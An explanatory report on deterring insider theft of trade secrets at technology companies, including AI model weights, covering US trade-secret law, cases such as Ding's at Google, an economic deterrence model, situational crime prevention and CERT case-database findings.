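# Deterring insiders who steal trade secrets from technology companies

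## What trade-secret theft by an insider is, and what the law can do about it

Insider theft of trade secrets is the taking of confidential business information by someone whose work gives them access to it. Employees of technology companies have taken chip designs, self-driving-car code and documents about AI data centres to rivals, their own start-ups and companies abroad. Most kept copies of files they could already open for work. Either the prospect of punishment or a control that keeps files from leaving the company might stop such employees. American law links the two, because a company that did little to guard a file may have no trade secret to enforce once the file is taken.

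### The basic terms

An *insider* is an employee, contractor or business partner with authorised access to an organisation's systems or premises. Examples include a chip designer on the payroll and a supplier's technician with a badge for the data centre. Insiders start with access that hackers lack. In *Spotlight On*, Collins, Spooner and colleagues (2013) examined 29 cases in which insiders stole from US organisations to benefit foreign ones. In the cases where they knew the method, no insider had used malicious code or exploited a technical flaw.

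A *trade secret* is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. The internal specification of an unreleased processor would normally qualify. The federal definition, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), covers financial, scientific and engineering information of every type, in any medium. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries in the federal courts of the western states, excludes the skills and talents an employee develops at work, but facts the employee has memorised can still be secrets. An engineer who changes jobs may therefore keep using a general knowledge of processor design, but has no right to give the new employer the former employer's specification.

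*Exfiltration* means moving information out of an organisation's control without permission, such as by sending the specification to a personal email account. Reading the specification at one's desk is not exfiltration.

Two kinds of trade secret matter particularly in AI. *Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, such as Google's Gemini, and whoever holds them can run the model. Nobody can memorise billions of numbers, so a thief has to move files. *Algorithmic insights* are the techniques and design know-how behind an AI system, held in code, documents and people's heads. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, includes a typical example: design documents for the software that assigns groups of Google's own AI chips to different workloads. Someone who understands such a document can remember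 much of it and doesn't need to copy the file. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) sets out the Justice Department's position that taking a trade secret by memorising it is still theft. The department also acknowledges that tangible evidence of copying makes such a case easier to prove, because a defendant can otherwise claim to have come up with the same idea independently.

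### Reasonable measures

The owner must take "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret. According to the Congressional Research Service, an owner would ordinarily limit access to the information and tell employees that it is confidential. Courts have considered whether a confidentiality agreement existed, what precautions the company took, how the information was disclosed and how far it had already become public. In one criminal case, an appeals court accepted the precautions that the tyre-maker Goodyear took to keep its assembly machines secret. Goodyear had a fence and a security checkpoint, and visitors had to get advance permission, sign confidentiality agreements and promise not to take photographs. The court added that a company need not withhold information about its machines from employees who need them for their work.

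An owner who does not take steps to protect a secret can lose legal protection for it. John Snyder, a fired employee, sued his former employer over a list of 40,000 insurance brokers that he had brought from an earlier job. He lost in the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit because he had not properly safeguarded the list, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Court Affirms Ruling Axing Former Employee’s Trade Secret Claims* (2025). Snyder had kept it on personal devices and a work laptop with no password protection or confidentiality marking, and had put no restrictions on the people who received it, according to Today's General Counsel's *Trade Secret Claims and Ownership Limits in the Tenth Circuit*. In this case the employee claimed the secret, whereas in a case of insider theft the company would, but the same reasoning would defeat a company that left its source code on an open drive.

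Courts have not settled how much a company must do to protect its secrets. WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2025) describes a 2025 dispute over software code in which the Fourth Circuit declined to rule out that confidentiality terms in employment contracts could be enough by themselves. At that early stage of the case, the company only had to make a plausible allegation, so the decision is weak support for relying on contract terms alone.

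Large companies usually meet the legal standard for protecting their secrets. Prosecutors alleged that Google restricted the documents in Ding's case to employees whose duties related to them. Ding's lawyers replied that more than 160,000 employees could open many of them, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The jury convicted him anyway. Badges, training sessions and signed agreements can satisfy a court without making a file difficult to copy, so a security team that aims only to meet the legal standard may do little to prevent theft.

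### The two federal crimes

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created both of the main federal offences, whose current text appears in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage*. *Theft of trade secrets*, 18 U.S.C. § 1832, needs no link to a foreign state. Prosecutors must prove that:

- the information was a trade secret related to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, or intended for it;
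- the defendant knowingly stole it, copied or sent it without authorisation, or received it knowing that someone had stolen it;
- the defendant meant it to bring an economic benefit to someone other than the owner;
- the defendant intended to injure the owner, or knew that injury would follow.

The theft can be for the thief's own benefit. An insider who had permission to read a file can still be guilty of copying it, because the copying itself must be authorised. Prosecutors have to prove what the defendant intended or knew about the gain to others or themselves and the harm to the owner, but not that anyone made money or that the owner lost any. Attempts and conspiracies carry the same maximum penalties as completed thefts. Some appeals courts have held that a defendant can be guilty of an attempt even if the information was not a trade secret, provided the defendant believed it was. Weak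 protection by the owner therefore does not always end a prosecution.

Courts disagree about how much the defendant has to know. The Congressional Research Service describes some decisions in which the defendant only had to know that the information belonged to the company, and others in which prosecutors had to show that the defendant knew it had the general attributes of a trade secret. Confidentiality labels and training are also useful because they make it hard for defendants to claim ignorance.

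*Economic espionage*, 18 U.S.C. § 1831, requires that the defendant intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agent. This element replaces several in the other offence.

| | Theft of trade secrets (§ 1832) | Economic espionage (§ 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended beneficiary | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, or an entity or agent tied to one |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Economic, reputational, strategic or tactical |
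| Injury to the owner | Defendant must intend it or know of it | Not an element |
| Link to commerce | Necessary | Not an element |
| Maximum for an individual, per count | 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine | 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine |
| Maximum fine for an organisation, per count | $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater | $10 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater |

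For either crime, a court may exceed the standard fine and impose up to twice the gain or loss from the offence. It must also order restitution to the victim.

Taking trade secrets abroad does not by itself make the theft economic espionage. A company counts as a "foreign instrumentality" only if a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates it, and a private start-up in Shanghai ordinarily fails that test. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in Ding's case that the foreign government need not have sponsored or coordinated the theft, according to Courthouse News. But he later threw out the jury's espionage verdicts because the evidence showed at most that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The theft convictions stood. Prosecutors also need approval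 from senior Justice Department officials to charge economic espionage, but not to charge theft under § 1832. An engineer who takes files to a private company, at home or abroad, therefore mainly risks a § 1832 charge, which carries up to ten years in prison.

The ten-year maximum applies to each count, so seven counts of theft carry up to 70 years, but the sentence a judge imposes can be far below the maximum. The judge sets it after considering the US Sentencing Guidelines, which give advisory ranges based on the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's record, and the general sentencing statute, 18 U.S.C. § 3553 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). Ding, with seven theft convictions, received a year less a day, as Miller reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Chenguang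 Gong, an engineer who pleaded guilty to a single count over missile-detection technology, received 46 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. A realistic estimate of what potential thieves have to fear starts from sentences like these, discounted for the chance that nobody notices the theft or brings a case.

### Civil suits and contracts

Many thefts never reach a prosecutor. The higher burden of proof in criminal cases probably discourages some prosecutions, and cases involving foreign actors or massive harm are the most likely to attract attention, according to Law360's *When Trade Secret Litigation And Criminal Law Collide* (2025). The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners sue under federal law themselves, on terms set out in the U.S. Code's *Civil proceedings*. They can sue even insiders who were authorized to see the material, because misappropriation includes disclosing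 or using a secret without consent after learning it under a duty to protect it.

An owner who wins can recover its losses and the defendant's unjust gains, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court may also award legal fees and extra damages of up to twice the original amount. The owner has three years to sue from when it discovered the theft or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. The law covers conduct abroad if the offender is American or if someone committed an act in furtherance of the offence in the United States.

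Stopping the use of the secret is often more urgent than recovering money. A court can issue an *injunction*, an order that forbids the defendant to use or disclose the secret, whether misappropriation has occurred or is only threatened. But the court may not bar someone from taking a new job, and any conditions it sets on that job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows". In extraordinary circumstances, a judge may order the seizure of property without warning the other side. The owner must show, among other things, that the defendant has the secret and would hide or destroy the material if given notice. A hearing must follow within seven days. Seizure comes closer than any other civil remedy to getting a file back, but it helps only an owner who already knows who has the file and roughly where it is.

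The federal statute also leaves other remedies in place, including those under state law. Most technology employees have signed a confidentiality agreement. If they break it, the employer can sue for breach of contract, generally without having to prove that the material was a trade secret. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Google's agreement requires employees to hold confidential information in strict confidence, use it only for Google's benefit and keep no copies when they leave.

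The US government can also sanction beneficiaries abroad. In October 2026, it sanctioned the Shanghai company that Ding founded and four entities linked to its investor, under a 2023 law on significant thefts of American trade secrets. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to Voice of America's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

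### Deterring, blocking, detecting and punishing

Laws and security measures can stop theft at different points. They deter it when they change an engineer's mind before the engineer takes any files. Deterrence depends on what the engineer believes about the risk, so it cannot work on someone who has never thought about getting caught.

Blocking works whatever the engineer believes. *Access controls* are technical and organisational limits on who can reach, copy or move information, along with the monitoring that supports them. A familiar form is *least privilege*, giving each person only the access their work requires, which Collins and colleagues advise companies to consider. It does little against an engineer whose work requires the file. The company then has to let the engineer use the file while preventing a copy from leaving, which is harder to build.

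A company can recover a stolen secret if it detects the theft soon enough. In two of the 29 thefts that Collins and colleagues studied, the insider had a one-way ticket to the beneficiary's country and was caught in an airport search before leaving. Recovery is less certain with digital files than with stolen goods because the owner cannot easily tell how many copies exist. The same researchers warn that once the information is abroad, it can be very difficult to recover, and the insider may be impossible to find or arrest.

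Punishment comes too late to protect a file already taken, unless a court order keeps a competitor from using it. Punishment prevents theft mostly by deterring other engineers. A late injunction may still save much of the value of a chip design that a rival would need years to turn into a product. An injunction protects model weights less well, because a buyer with suitable hardware can run the model at once.

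Researchers study deterrence indirectly because nobody can count the engineers who thought about taking a file and then left it alone. Criminologists have theories of how punishment and opportunity affect offending. Case databases show who steals and when, but they cover only thieves who were caught. Court records give far more detail about fewer people, including what some of them did and wrote during the theft. Surveys record what ordinary employees say they would do, which may differ from how they would behave. Enforcement statistics cover how often prosecutors bring cases and what sentences follow. Studies of security controls, including the research institute RAND's graded security levels for model weights, concern how hard a theft would be for someone who has already decided to try.

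## How penalties and access controls are each supposed to stop a theft

Economists have a simple model of crime that makes it possible to compare penalties with access controls.

### The decision to steal

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay first published in 1968, treats crime as an ordinary economic choice. People offend if they expect to gain more from the crime than from spending the same time and resources on something else. In Becker's view, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs.

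Becker wrote the expected value of an offence as p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y). Here Y is the income from the crime, including any psychological reward, f is the punishment converted into money, p is the probability of conviction, and U is the satisfaction a person gets from an amount of money. For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, this reduces to Y − p × f.

An insider's version needs two more terms, because a stolen file may turn out to be worthless and because stealing can bring guilt or shame. The insider steals if

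**s × G > p × C + M**

where:

- s is the chance that the theft pays off;
- G is the gain if it does;
- p is the perceived certainty of punishment, meaning how likely the insider thinks detection and punishment are;
- C is what the punishment would cost the insider;
- M is the moral and social cost of stealing, even if no punishment follows.

G, C and M are dollar amounts measured relative to staying honest. The law mainly affects p and C, and access controls mainly affect s.

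C covers more than a fine. Becker counted a prison term as the earnings a person loses plus the value they place on their freedom, so the same sentence is a larger penalty for a well-paid engineer than for a poorly paid one. *Deterrence*, Nagin's review of the research, adds the disapproval of friends and family and the loss of social and economic standing, which may far exceed the formal penalty. An engineer might also lose unvested shares or a work visa.

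### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a rival offers an engineer $2 million for a chip design. The engineer has no moral qualms, expects a 50% chance of getting the money, and would lose $3 million if punished. The expected gain is 0.5 × $2 million, or $1 million, so the penalty deters the theft only if the engineer thinks the chance of punishment is above one third.

If the engineer believes that p is only 5%, the expected penalty is $150,000. The threat would work by itself only if C exceeded $20 million. Someone earning $500,000 a year would lose $5 million in pay over ten years in prison, so they would have to value their freedom at a further $1.5 million a year for C to reach $20 million. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, received less than one year. Larger fines cannot make up the difference because, as Becker pointed out, fines alone are not enough when the harm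 exceeds what the offender owns.

If the company blocks most of the ways to copy the design, and s falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the expected gain drops to $100,000 and the break-even p to about 3%. An engineer who believes the risk is 5% now leaves the design alone, although the law has not changed. The control deters only engineers who know about it. An engineer who doesn't will still try, and will probably fail.

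Conscience can have the same effect. At the original odds, and with p at 5%, an engineer whose M was above $850,000 would not steal.

In the inequality, doubling p has the same effect as doubling C. Yet criminologists have long found that certainty deters more than severity. Becker showed that this would be true if offenders enjoyed risk. Nagin's explanation is that much of the cost comes from being caught, whatever the sentence. If $2 million of the engineer's $3 million is a ruined career and $1 million is prison, doubling p from 5% to 10% raises the expected penalty from $150,000 to $300,000, whereas doubling the prison term raises it only to $200,000. Nagin also concludes that lengthening an already long sentence deters little or no additional crime.

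### Why the threat is weaker for this offender

An insider can leave the country, and extradition, the formal surrender of a suspect to another state, depends on treaties. The United States has treaties with over a hundred nations but not with many others, according to *An Abridged Sketch of Extradition To and From the United States* (Doyle, 2016). China is one of the countries without a treaty. The two governments do sometimes cooperate. For example, the United States returned two corruption suspects to China before a 2014 summit, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. But an engineer who plans to steal secrets and flee to China has little reason to expect China to send them back to the United States.

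In the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Weibao Wang* (2023), a grand jury charged a former Apple engineer with stealing trade secrets. Wang had already left San Francisco for mainland China, within hours of officers carrying out a search warrant. He could get ten years on each of six counts "if extradited and convicted", according to Quartz. Prosecutors have had similar trouble with hackers based in China. The Justice Department has convicted only one Chinese intelligence officer extradited on hacking charges, according to the think tank FDD (2026).

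In the worked example, suppose the engineer sees a 5% chance of being identified and, if identified, a 20% chance of still being within reach of arrest. Then p is 1%, and C would have to exceed $100 million. But exile is itself a hardship, since a fugitive can't safely visit any country that might extradite them and may leave a family behind. It is less of a hardship for someone who was planning to move home anyway.

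A foreign backer can change several terms at once. A salary or investment raises G, a laboratory able to use the secret raises s, and a job beyond the reach of American courts lowers both p and C. One response is to threaten the backer as well as the engineer. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields. Its top priority by importance was a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. The sanctions on Ding's company and the entities linked to its investor were a small step of this kind.

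Delay matters too, because the money may arrive within months and the trial years later. If the engineer discounts future costs at 10% a year, a $3 million punishment five years away is equivalent to $1.9 million today, and the break-even p rises from 33% to 54%. This calculation overstates the effect of delay if the engineer would lose their job and reputation on arrest. Nagin adds that delay has an ambiguous effect in theory, because everyone would rather pay a fine later but some people would rather get a prison term over with.

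Some engineers don't think of what they are doing as theft. Someone who spent three years writing a program may feel entitled to keep a copy, in which case M is close to zero. They may never estimate p, because people seldom ask how likely they are to go to prison for something that seems harmless.

### Changing the opportunity

*Situational crime prevention* is the branch of criminology that deals with the settings of crimes instead of the people who commit them. *Situational Crime Prevention* (Clarke, 1997) defines it as reducing opportunities for highly specific kinds of crime by changing the immediate environment, so that offenders find the crime harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable. In one of the book's examples, robbers kept attacking stagecoaches carrying silver from a mine during the California Gold Rush. The mine began to cast its silver in 400-pound cubes, which even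 a gang could not carry off on horseback. This changed neither the robbers' desire for silver nor the penalty for robbery.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* groups the current list of methods under five aims. All five have equivalents for insiders:

| Aim | Example from other crimes | Possible equivalent for an insider | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
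| Increase the effort | Steering-column locks | Blocking USB drives and personal cloud accounts | Lowers s |
| Increase the risks | Security cameras that staff watch | Alerts on unusually large downloads | Raises p |
| Reduce the rewards | Car radios that need a code | Files that open only on company machines | Lowers G |
| Reduce provocations | Efficient queues and polite service | Fair handling of disputes over pay or credit | Raises M |
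| Remove excuses | Signs saying that shoplifting is stealing | A reminder of who owns a file when someone copies it | Raises M |

Penalties and access controls can overlap. Download alerts, for example, are an access control, but they also make prosecution more likely, so an engineer who knows about them has more reason to fear it.

Security researchers have applied the approach to employees by writing out a crime as a sequence of steps and looking for a control at each one. In one British case, a council had divided invoice approval among several people to prevent fraud, but an employee waited for colleagues to leave the office and used their unlocked computers to approve fictitious invoices. Computers that locked automatically after a few idle minutes could have blocked that step.

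Situational prevention can reduce crime overall, despite the old criticism that blocked offenders simply go elsewhere, which criminologists call *displacement*. Clarke cites a review of 55 studies in which 22 found no displacement and none of the others found that it cancelled the whole benefit. West Germany tested this by accident in the 1980s, when police began to enforce a law requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets. Anyone who stole a motorcycle on impulse then risked being stopped unless they also had a helmet. Motorcycle thefts fell by more than 100,000 between 1980 and 1986, while car thefts rose by only a few thousand and bicycle thefts were lower in 1986 than in 1980.

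Insiders can't easily move to another victim, because their access comes with their job. They can look for another way to take the same information, such as photographing a screen, or for a less protected copy. When West Germany made steering locks compulsory on all cars, thefts fell and stayed down. Britain required them only on new cars, and thieves turned to older ones while they learned to defeat the locks. Insiders can likewise turn to copies on test servers if a company protects only its main code store.

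Controls also fail through neglect. Clarke notes that guards rarely watch cameras as closely as designers expect, and that residents prop open the security doors of their own buildings. When the stakes are high, offenders will test new defences and sometimes get past them. This is a particular concern for AI companies because most of Clarke's evidence is about thieves with far less skill and support than an engineer working for a foreign state.

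### Why one theft is enough

A company whose most valuable secret is a single file may lose nearly everything in one theft. It should therefore judge its defenses by the chance that at least one person steals the file, whereas police can call a campaign against burglary a success if it halves the number of burglaries. If n people have access and each independently has a yearly chance q of stealing the file, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

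| People with access | Yearly chance that each steals | Chance of at least one theft in a year | In five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 39% | 92% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 39% | 92% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 5% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 5% | 22% |

If 1,000 people have access and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing in a given year, a theft that year is more likely than not. Halving each person's chance of stealing reduces the risk of a theft to 39%, and so does halving the number of people with access. Cutting access to 50 people reduces it to 5%, as would a penalty that made each of the 1,000 people one-twentieth as likely to steal.

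The case for restricting access therefore depends on whether a company can cut the number of people with access by a larger proportion than penalties would cut each person's chance of stealing. A manager can remove 950 names from an access list in an afternoon, provided those people can do their jobs without the file. Nobody knows how to make employees 20 times less likely to steal by threatening them. Nagin describes a study of California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction can bring 25 years or more in prison. Arrest rates were about 20% lower among people with two strikes than in a similar group without two strikes. A 20% reduction in each employee's chance of stealing would lower the 63% risk only to 55%.

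The figures are illustrative, and the formula assumes that each person decides independently and has the same chance of stealing. Neither assumption is quite true. If one insider recruits colleagues, thefts come in clusters, and the chance of at least one theft is lower than the formula gives for the same average number of thefts. The 50 people who keep their access are also probably the ones a foreign recruiter most wants to recruit, so their individual chances of stealing may rise, and the company would gain less than the table shows.

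Restricting access can also leave a large group of people who could steal. Slashdot's *DOJ Charges Former Apple Engineer With Theft of Autonomous Car Tech* reports that Wang worked with databases that only 2,700 of Apple's 135,000 employees could open. That excluded 98% of the staff, but if each of the 2,700 had a 0.1% chance of stealing in a given year, at least one theft would still occur in 93% of years.

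### Objections to the model

Most people have little idea how likely punishment is. *Missing Link in General Deterrence Research* (Kleck, Sever and colleagues, 2005) compared city residents' beliefs about punishment with actual punishment levels. The researchers interviewed 1,500 people in 54 large urban counties by telephone, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. A follow-up, *Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research* (2022), found that perceptions still did not match reality.

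Becker defended the theory by arguing that it does not require perfect knowledge or "lightning-fast calculation". In the inequality, p is what the insider believes, and a mistaken belief can still guide a decision. Apel reviewed the research in *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime* and concluded that people know legal penalties imperfectly but respond to changes in enforcement, especially for behaviour that matters to them personally. An engineer who knows nothing about national prosecution rates may therefore still notice when security staff question a colleague about a download.

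This defence preserves the model but makes penalties harder to use, because prosecuting more thieves doesn't deter engineers who never hear about it. Publicity can help for a while. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) describes a well-publicised crackdown on drunk driving that reduced offences until drivers realised that the risk of getting caught was still low.

Tyler also cites an estimate that a perceived risk below about 30% has little or no effect on behaviour. (The break-even point in the worked example is close to this by coincidence.) If the estimate holds for insiders, raising p from 5% to 10% would deter almost nobody, although the inequality implies that it should deter some people. Tyler proposes concentrating enforcement on selected places and people until the risk there is high. A company could do this by closely monitoring the few systems that hold its most valuable files,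 which is easier when fewer people use them.

A deeper objection is that most people obey rules for reasons other than fear. Tyler, a social psychologist, argues that people's belief in an authority's right to make rules influences them more than the threat of punishment does, and that this belief depends largely on whether they think the authority treats them fairly. The inequality can account for this through M, because an employee who thinks the company's rules are fair feels worse about breaking them.

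But M may depend on the other terms. Tyler describes research suggesting that when an authority attaches a penalty to an act, people treat the penalty as a price and lose some of their moral reluctance. Suppose a company introduces intrusive surveillance that raises p from 5% to 10%. In the worked example, that adds $150,000 to the expected penalty. If resentment lowers M by $200,000, employees become more willing to steal.

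How an authority enforces its rules may prevent this. Tyler cites an experiment in which police were trained to treat the public fairly and then sent in large numbers to high-crime areas. Crime fell, and residents came to see the police as more legitimate. A company could try the same approach by telling engineers what it monitors and why, and by hearing their side before accusing them.

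## Case databases: who steals, when and why

The economic model of theft does not settle what real insiders hoped to gain, how far ahead they planned or whether they needed more access than they already had. Much of the public evidence on these questions comes from the CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has collected American insider cases since 2001.

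### How CERT builds its database

CERT started with about 150 cases, which it studied jointly with the US Secret Service. By 2021 it had more than 3,000, according to Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021). Most concern fraud, sabotage of computer systems or other misconduct. Thefts of intellectual property, CERT's term for any information that an organisation owns and wants to keep secret, are a small part of the collection. In early 2011, they made up just over 80 of about 550 cases.

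Most of CERT's studies have used cases in which the crime took place in the United States, a US court dealt with the offender, and there was enough information to understand what happened. Researchers search court records and news reports, and sometimes have investigators' notes or interviews. They fill in standard fields for each case, such as the insider's job, what the insider took, how the insider got it out and who noticed. A codebook defines the fields so that different researchers record the same facts in the same way.

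The sources vary in quality. A court file may list every download, while a newspaper article may say only that an engineer took "confidential files". Researchers can record only what somebody wrote down, and a prosecutor may have no reason to mention that a thief was unhappy at work. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) reports signs of disgruntlement in only 4.6% of insiders across all types of crime. In 48 thefts of intellectual property that CERT examined closely, the figure was 23%. Thieves of trade secrets may be unhappier than fraudsters, but the closer reading of those 48 cases probably explains some of the gap.

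### What a database of caught thieves leaves out

The incidents in the database were "successfully detected" and mostly led to legal action, according to the Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threat Incidents Involving Supply Chain Risk* (2019). But in a survey cited in *An Analysis of Technical Observations in Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Cases* (Hanley, Dean and colleagues, 2011), organisations handled 72% of insider incidents internally, without legal action or the police. The database may also omit engineers who flee before trial, as Weibao Wang of Apple did.

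These gaps can distort the picture of how thieves behave. Suppose that 50 employees steal in a rush before resigning and another 50 steal slowly over several years. Suppose also that companies catch 40% of the first group, because they check the computers of people who leave, but only 10% of the second. The database will then contain 20 rushed thefts and 5 slow ones, so 80% of its cases will be rushed, compared with half of all the thefts.

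The database also has no comparison group of honest employees. If a third of thieves were dissatisfied with their jobs, dissatisfaction is a useful warning sign only if it was less common among their honest colleagues.

The database leaves out everyone whom the threat of prison deterred and most of the people whom access controls stopped. It therefore cannot be used to estimate what share of would-be thieves penalties deter, or to determine whether penalties or controls prevent more theft. The cases do show what successful thieves were trying to achieve and which obstacles would have hindered them.

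### The entitled independent

Moore, Cappelli and colleagues (2011), in *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property*, sorted the 48 thefts into two profiles. They developed the profiles through group discussion and accept that other researchers might divide the cases differently. They also warn that nobody can generalise from these cases to all such thefts with any confidence.

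In 27 cases, the thief was an *entitled independent*, an insider who acts mostly alone and often takes work he feels is his own to use in a new job or side business. In the researchers' account, an engineer spends years on a product and comes to think of it as his. Praise can strengthen the feeling. One employee whom a researcher considered a serious risk had been hearing that his efforts had saved the company "millions of dollars". Then the company refuses the engineer a raise, promotion or transfer, or he faces possible layoffs. He looks for another job, gets an offer and copies files to take with him.

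Few cases include every step. Dissatisfaction played a part in 33% of these cases, so a manager who watched only for unhappy employees would have missed most of the thieves. The evidence for entitlement is also weaker than the name "entitled independents" suggests, because entitlement is hard to measure without interviews. Only 37% of entitled independents had helped to develop what they stole. The researchers' figure of 60% also includes those who had signed an agreement about who owned it, but signing an agreement that the company owns something is hardly a sign of feeling entitled to it.

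The evidence of entitlement is better for programmers. Hanley and colleagues reviewed 50 thefts, ten of which involved source code, and found that insiders often claimed to own the code they had written. A company could respond by reminding programmers who owns the code, but the reminder would have to be more effective than the usual paperwork, since the thief had signed an intellectual property agreement in 41% of the entitled-independent cases. Nobody knows how many employees such agreements have deterred.

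A third of the entitled independents used the information to get a new job or to help a new employer. Another 37% had no specific plan and took it in case they ever needed it. In the economic model, these people had little to gain, so even a small expected penalty should have stopped them. They probably either gave the risk little thought or saw nothing wrong in taking the information. Blocking USB drives and personal email might have stopped them, since someone with no definite use for a file has little reason to look for a way around the block.

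*The CERT Guide to Insider Threats*, a book by CERT staff excerpted on InformIT, reports that very few thieves stole in order to sell, although CERT's researchers had expected most to want money. The thieves wanted an advantage in a new job, a business of their own or something to offer a foreign organisation. A conviction could therefore end the career that the theft was meant to help. The threat of dismissal would not have deterred most of them, because in 65% of the 48 cases the thief had already accepted another job or started a competing company.

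### The ambitious leader

The *ambitious leader* steals for a larger purpose and often recruits others. In 52% of these 21 cases, the insider planned to develop a competing product or win over the victim's clients. In 38%, the insider was working with a competitor to help a new employer, and in 10% the insider sold the information. A department head at a securities firm had his staff collect documents for a competitor, sent in resignation letters for the whole group over a weekend, and started work with them at the competitor the following week.

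| | Entitled independents (27 cases) | Ambitious leaders (21 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Showed signs of dissatisfaction | 33% | 10% |
| Broke an intellectual property agreement | 41% | 48% |
| Stole within their own area of work | 74% | 86% |
| Helped to develop what they stole | 37% | 62% |
| Planned more than a month before leaving | 33% | 71% |
| Began stealing more than a month before leaving | 19% | 43% |
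| Stole within a month of resigning | 52% | 62% |
| Explicitly deceived the employer | 22% | 43% |

The groups are small. The gap in dissatisfaction, for example, is 9 people against 2, so chance could explain part of it. In the study's figures, a higher percentage of ambitious leaders than entitled independents stole from their own area of work, and a higher percentage had helped develop the material, but the study concludes the opposite on both points.

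Access limits affected how ambitious leaders worked. In 52% of the cases, the lead insider had permission to use only part of the target material and had to find a way to get the rest. Some recruited colleagues. One woman asked her supervisor to put her on a special project, which gave her more access to highly sensitive information. A few weeks later, she left the country with a company laptop. Tighter limits would force more thieves to recruit help or ask for more access, and either step might alert somebody.

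Moore and colleagues found some behavioural or technical warning sign in every ambitious-leader case. These signs are less useful for detecting thieves than this suggests, because the researchers already knew who the thieves were, and honest engineers also ask for interesting projects and travel abroad.

The threat of punishment probably works best before a group begins to act. According to the researchers, people who have spent time on a plan become less likely to abandon it, and recruits may fear letting down their accomplices. Someone who has already handed over files can also be blackmailed.

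At least 12 of the 21 "ambitious leader" cases involved a single insider, since insiders worked with other insiders in only nine of the 48 thefts (about 19%). The category includes employees whom an outsider had persuaded to steal. It also includes all 12 thefts meant to benefit a foreign government or company, because the researchers treated a wish to help another country as a kind of recruitment.

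### Thefts for foreign organisations

Collins and colleagues examined 29 thefts with foreign beneficiaries. More than 70% of the insiders were scientists or engineers, compared with 21% of insiders who stole for American beneficiaries. Ten of the 29 cases involved someone with "senior" or "manager" in their job title. These people need access to valuable secrets for their work, which limits how much a company can protect itself by giving fewer people access.

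In 22 of the cases, the insider wanted to benefit an organisation or government in their country of birth. This does not show that foreign-born employees are more likely to steal. The researchers selected thefts with a foreign beneficiary, and people who offer secrets abroad are likely to do so where they have contacts and speak the language. The study gives no figure for the foreign-born engineers at the same companies who stole nothing. Investigators may also look more closely at employees with foreign ties.

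Insiders planned the theft in advance in 26 cases, which makes these offenders look more like the calculating criminal of the economic model than the engineer who keeps a copy just in case. The foreign organisation took part in the theft, or at least knew of it, in 18 cases. In six of those, it made the first contact and supplied money or technical help. In the other 12, it is unclear who approached whom. The remaining 11 insiders made the offer themselves and apparently got no help with the theft. A policy of threatening foreign backers would therefore have had an obvious target in only some cases.

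One of the 18 insiders received more than $150,000 over five years from a foreign company for secrets worth an estimated $45 million. He was sentenced to probation and home detention. The company paid a fine of more than $4 million, less than a tenth of the secrets' estimated value.

Thefts for foreign beneficiaries cost victims four times as much on average as domestic ones, but a few very large losses can dominate such averages. Across all of CERT's intellectual property cases, the mean actual loss was about $13.5 million and the median was $337,000, according to InformIT.

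### What least privilege could have blocked

Collins and colleagues knew what computer access the insider had in 21 of the 29 cases:

- 11 insiders had permission to open the material they stole;
- 6 had accounts on the company's systems but no permission to view that material;
- 4 had no authorised computer access, and used bribery, stolen passwords or deception to get it.

Least privilege might have helped even against the 11 who had permission, because companies often let people open files they do not need. In at least 14 of the 29 cases, an insider reached information that technical controls should have restricted to people who needed it. An engineer at a car manufacturer, for example, downloaded thousands of documents the night before leaving for a job abroad. The documents were worth more than $20 million, and most had nothing to do with the engineer's work.

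Stricter access controls would have made many of these thefts smaller, but might not have prevented them. In the 23 cases where the researchers could tell whether the stolen material related to the insider's job, five insiders took only job-related material and 18 took other material as well. All 23 therefore stole something connected with their own work, much of which they could presumably have opened under the strictest rules. Making thefts smaller helps a carmaker whose secrets are spread over thousands of documents, but it doesn't help an AI company if the one thing the insider needs for work is the file of model weights.

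The case counts also understate what least privilege (giving employees access only to what their jobs require) can do, because the databases leave out people who would have stolen a file but had no access to it.

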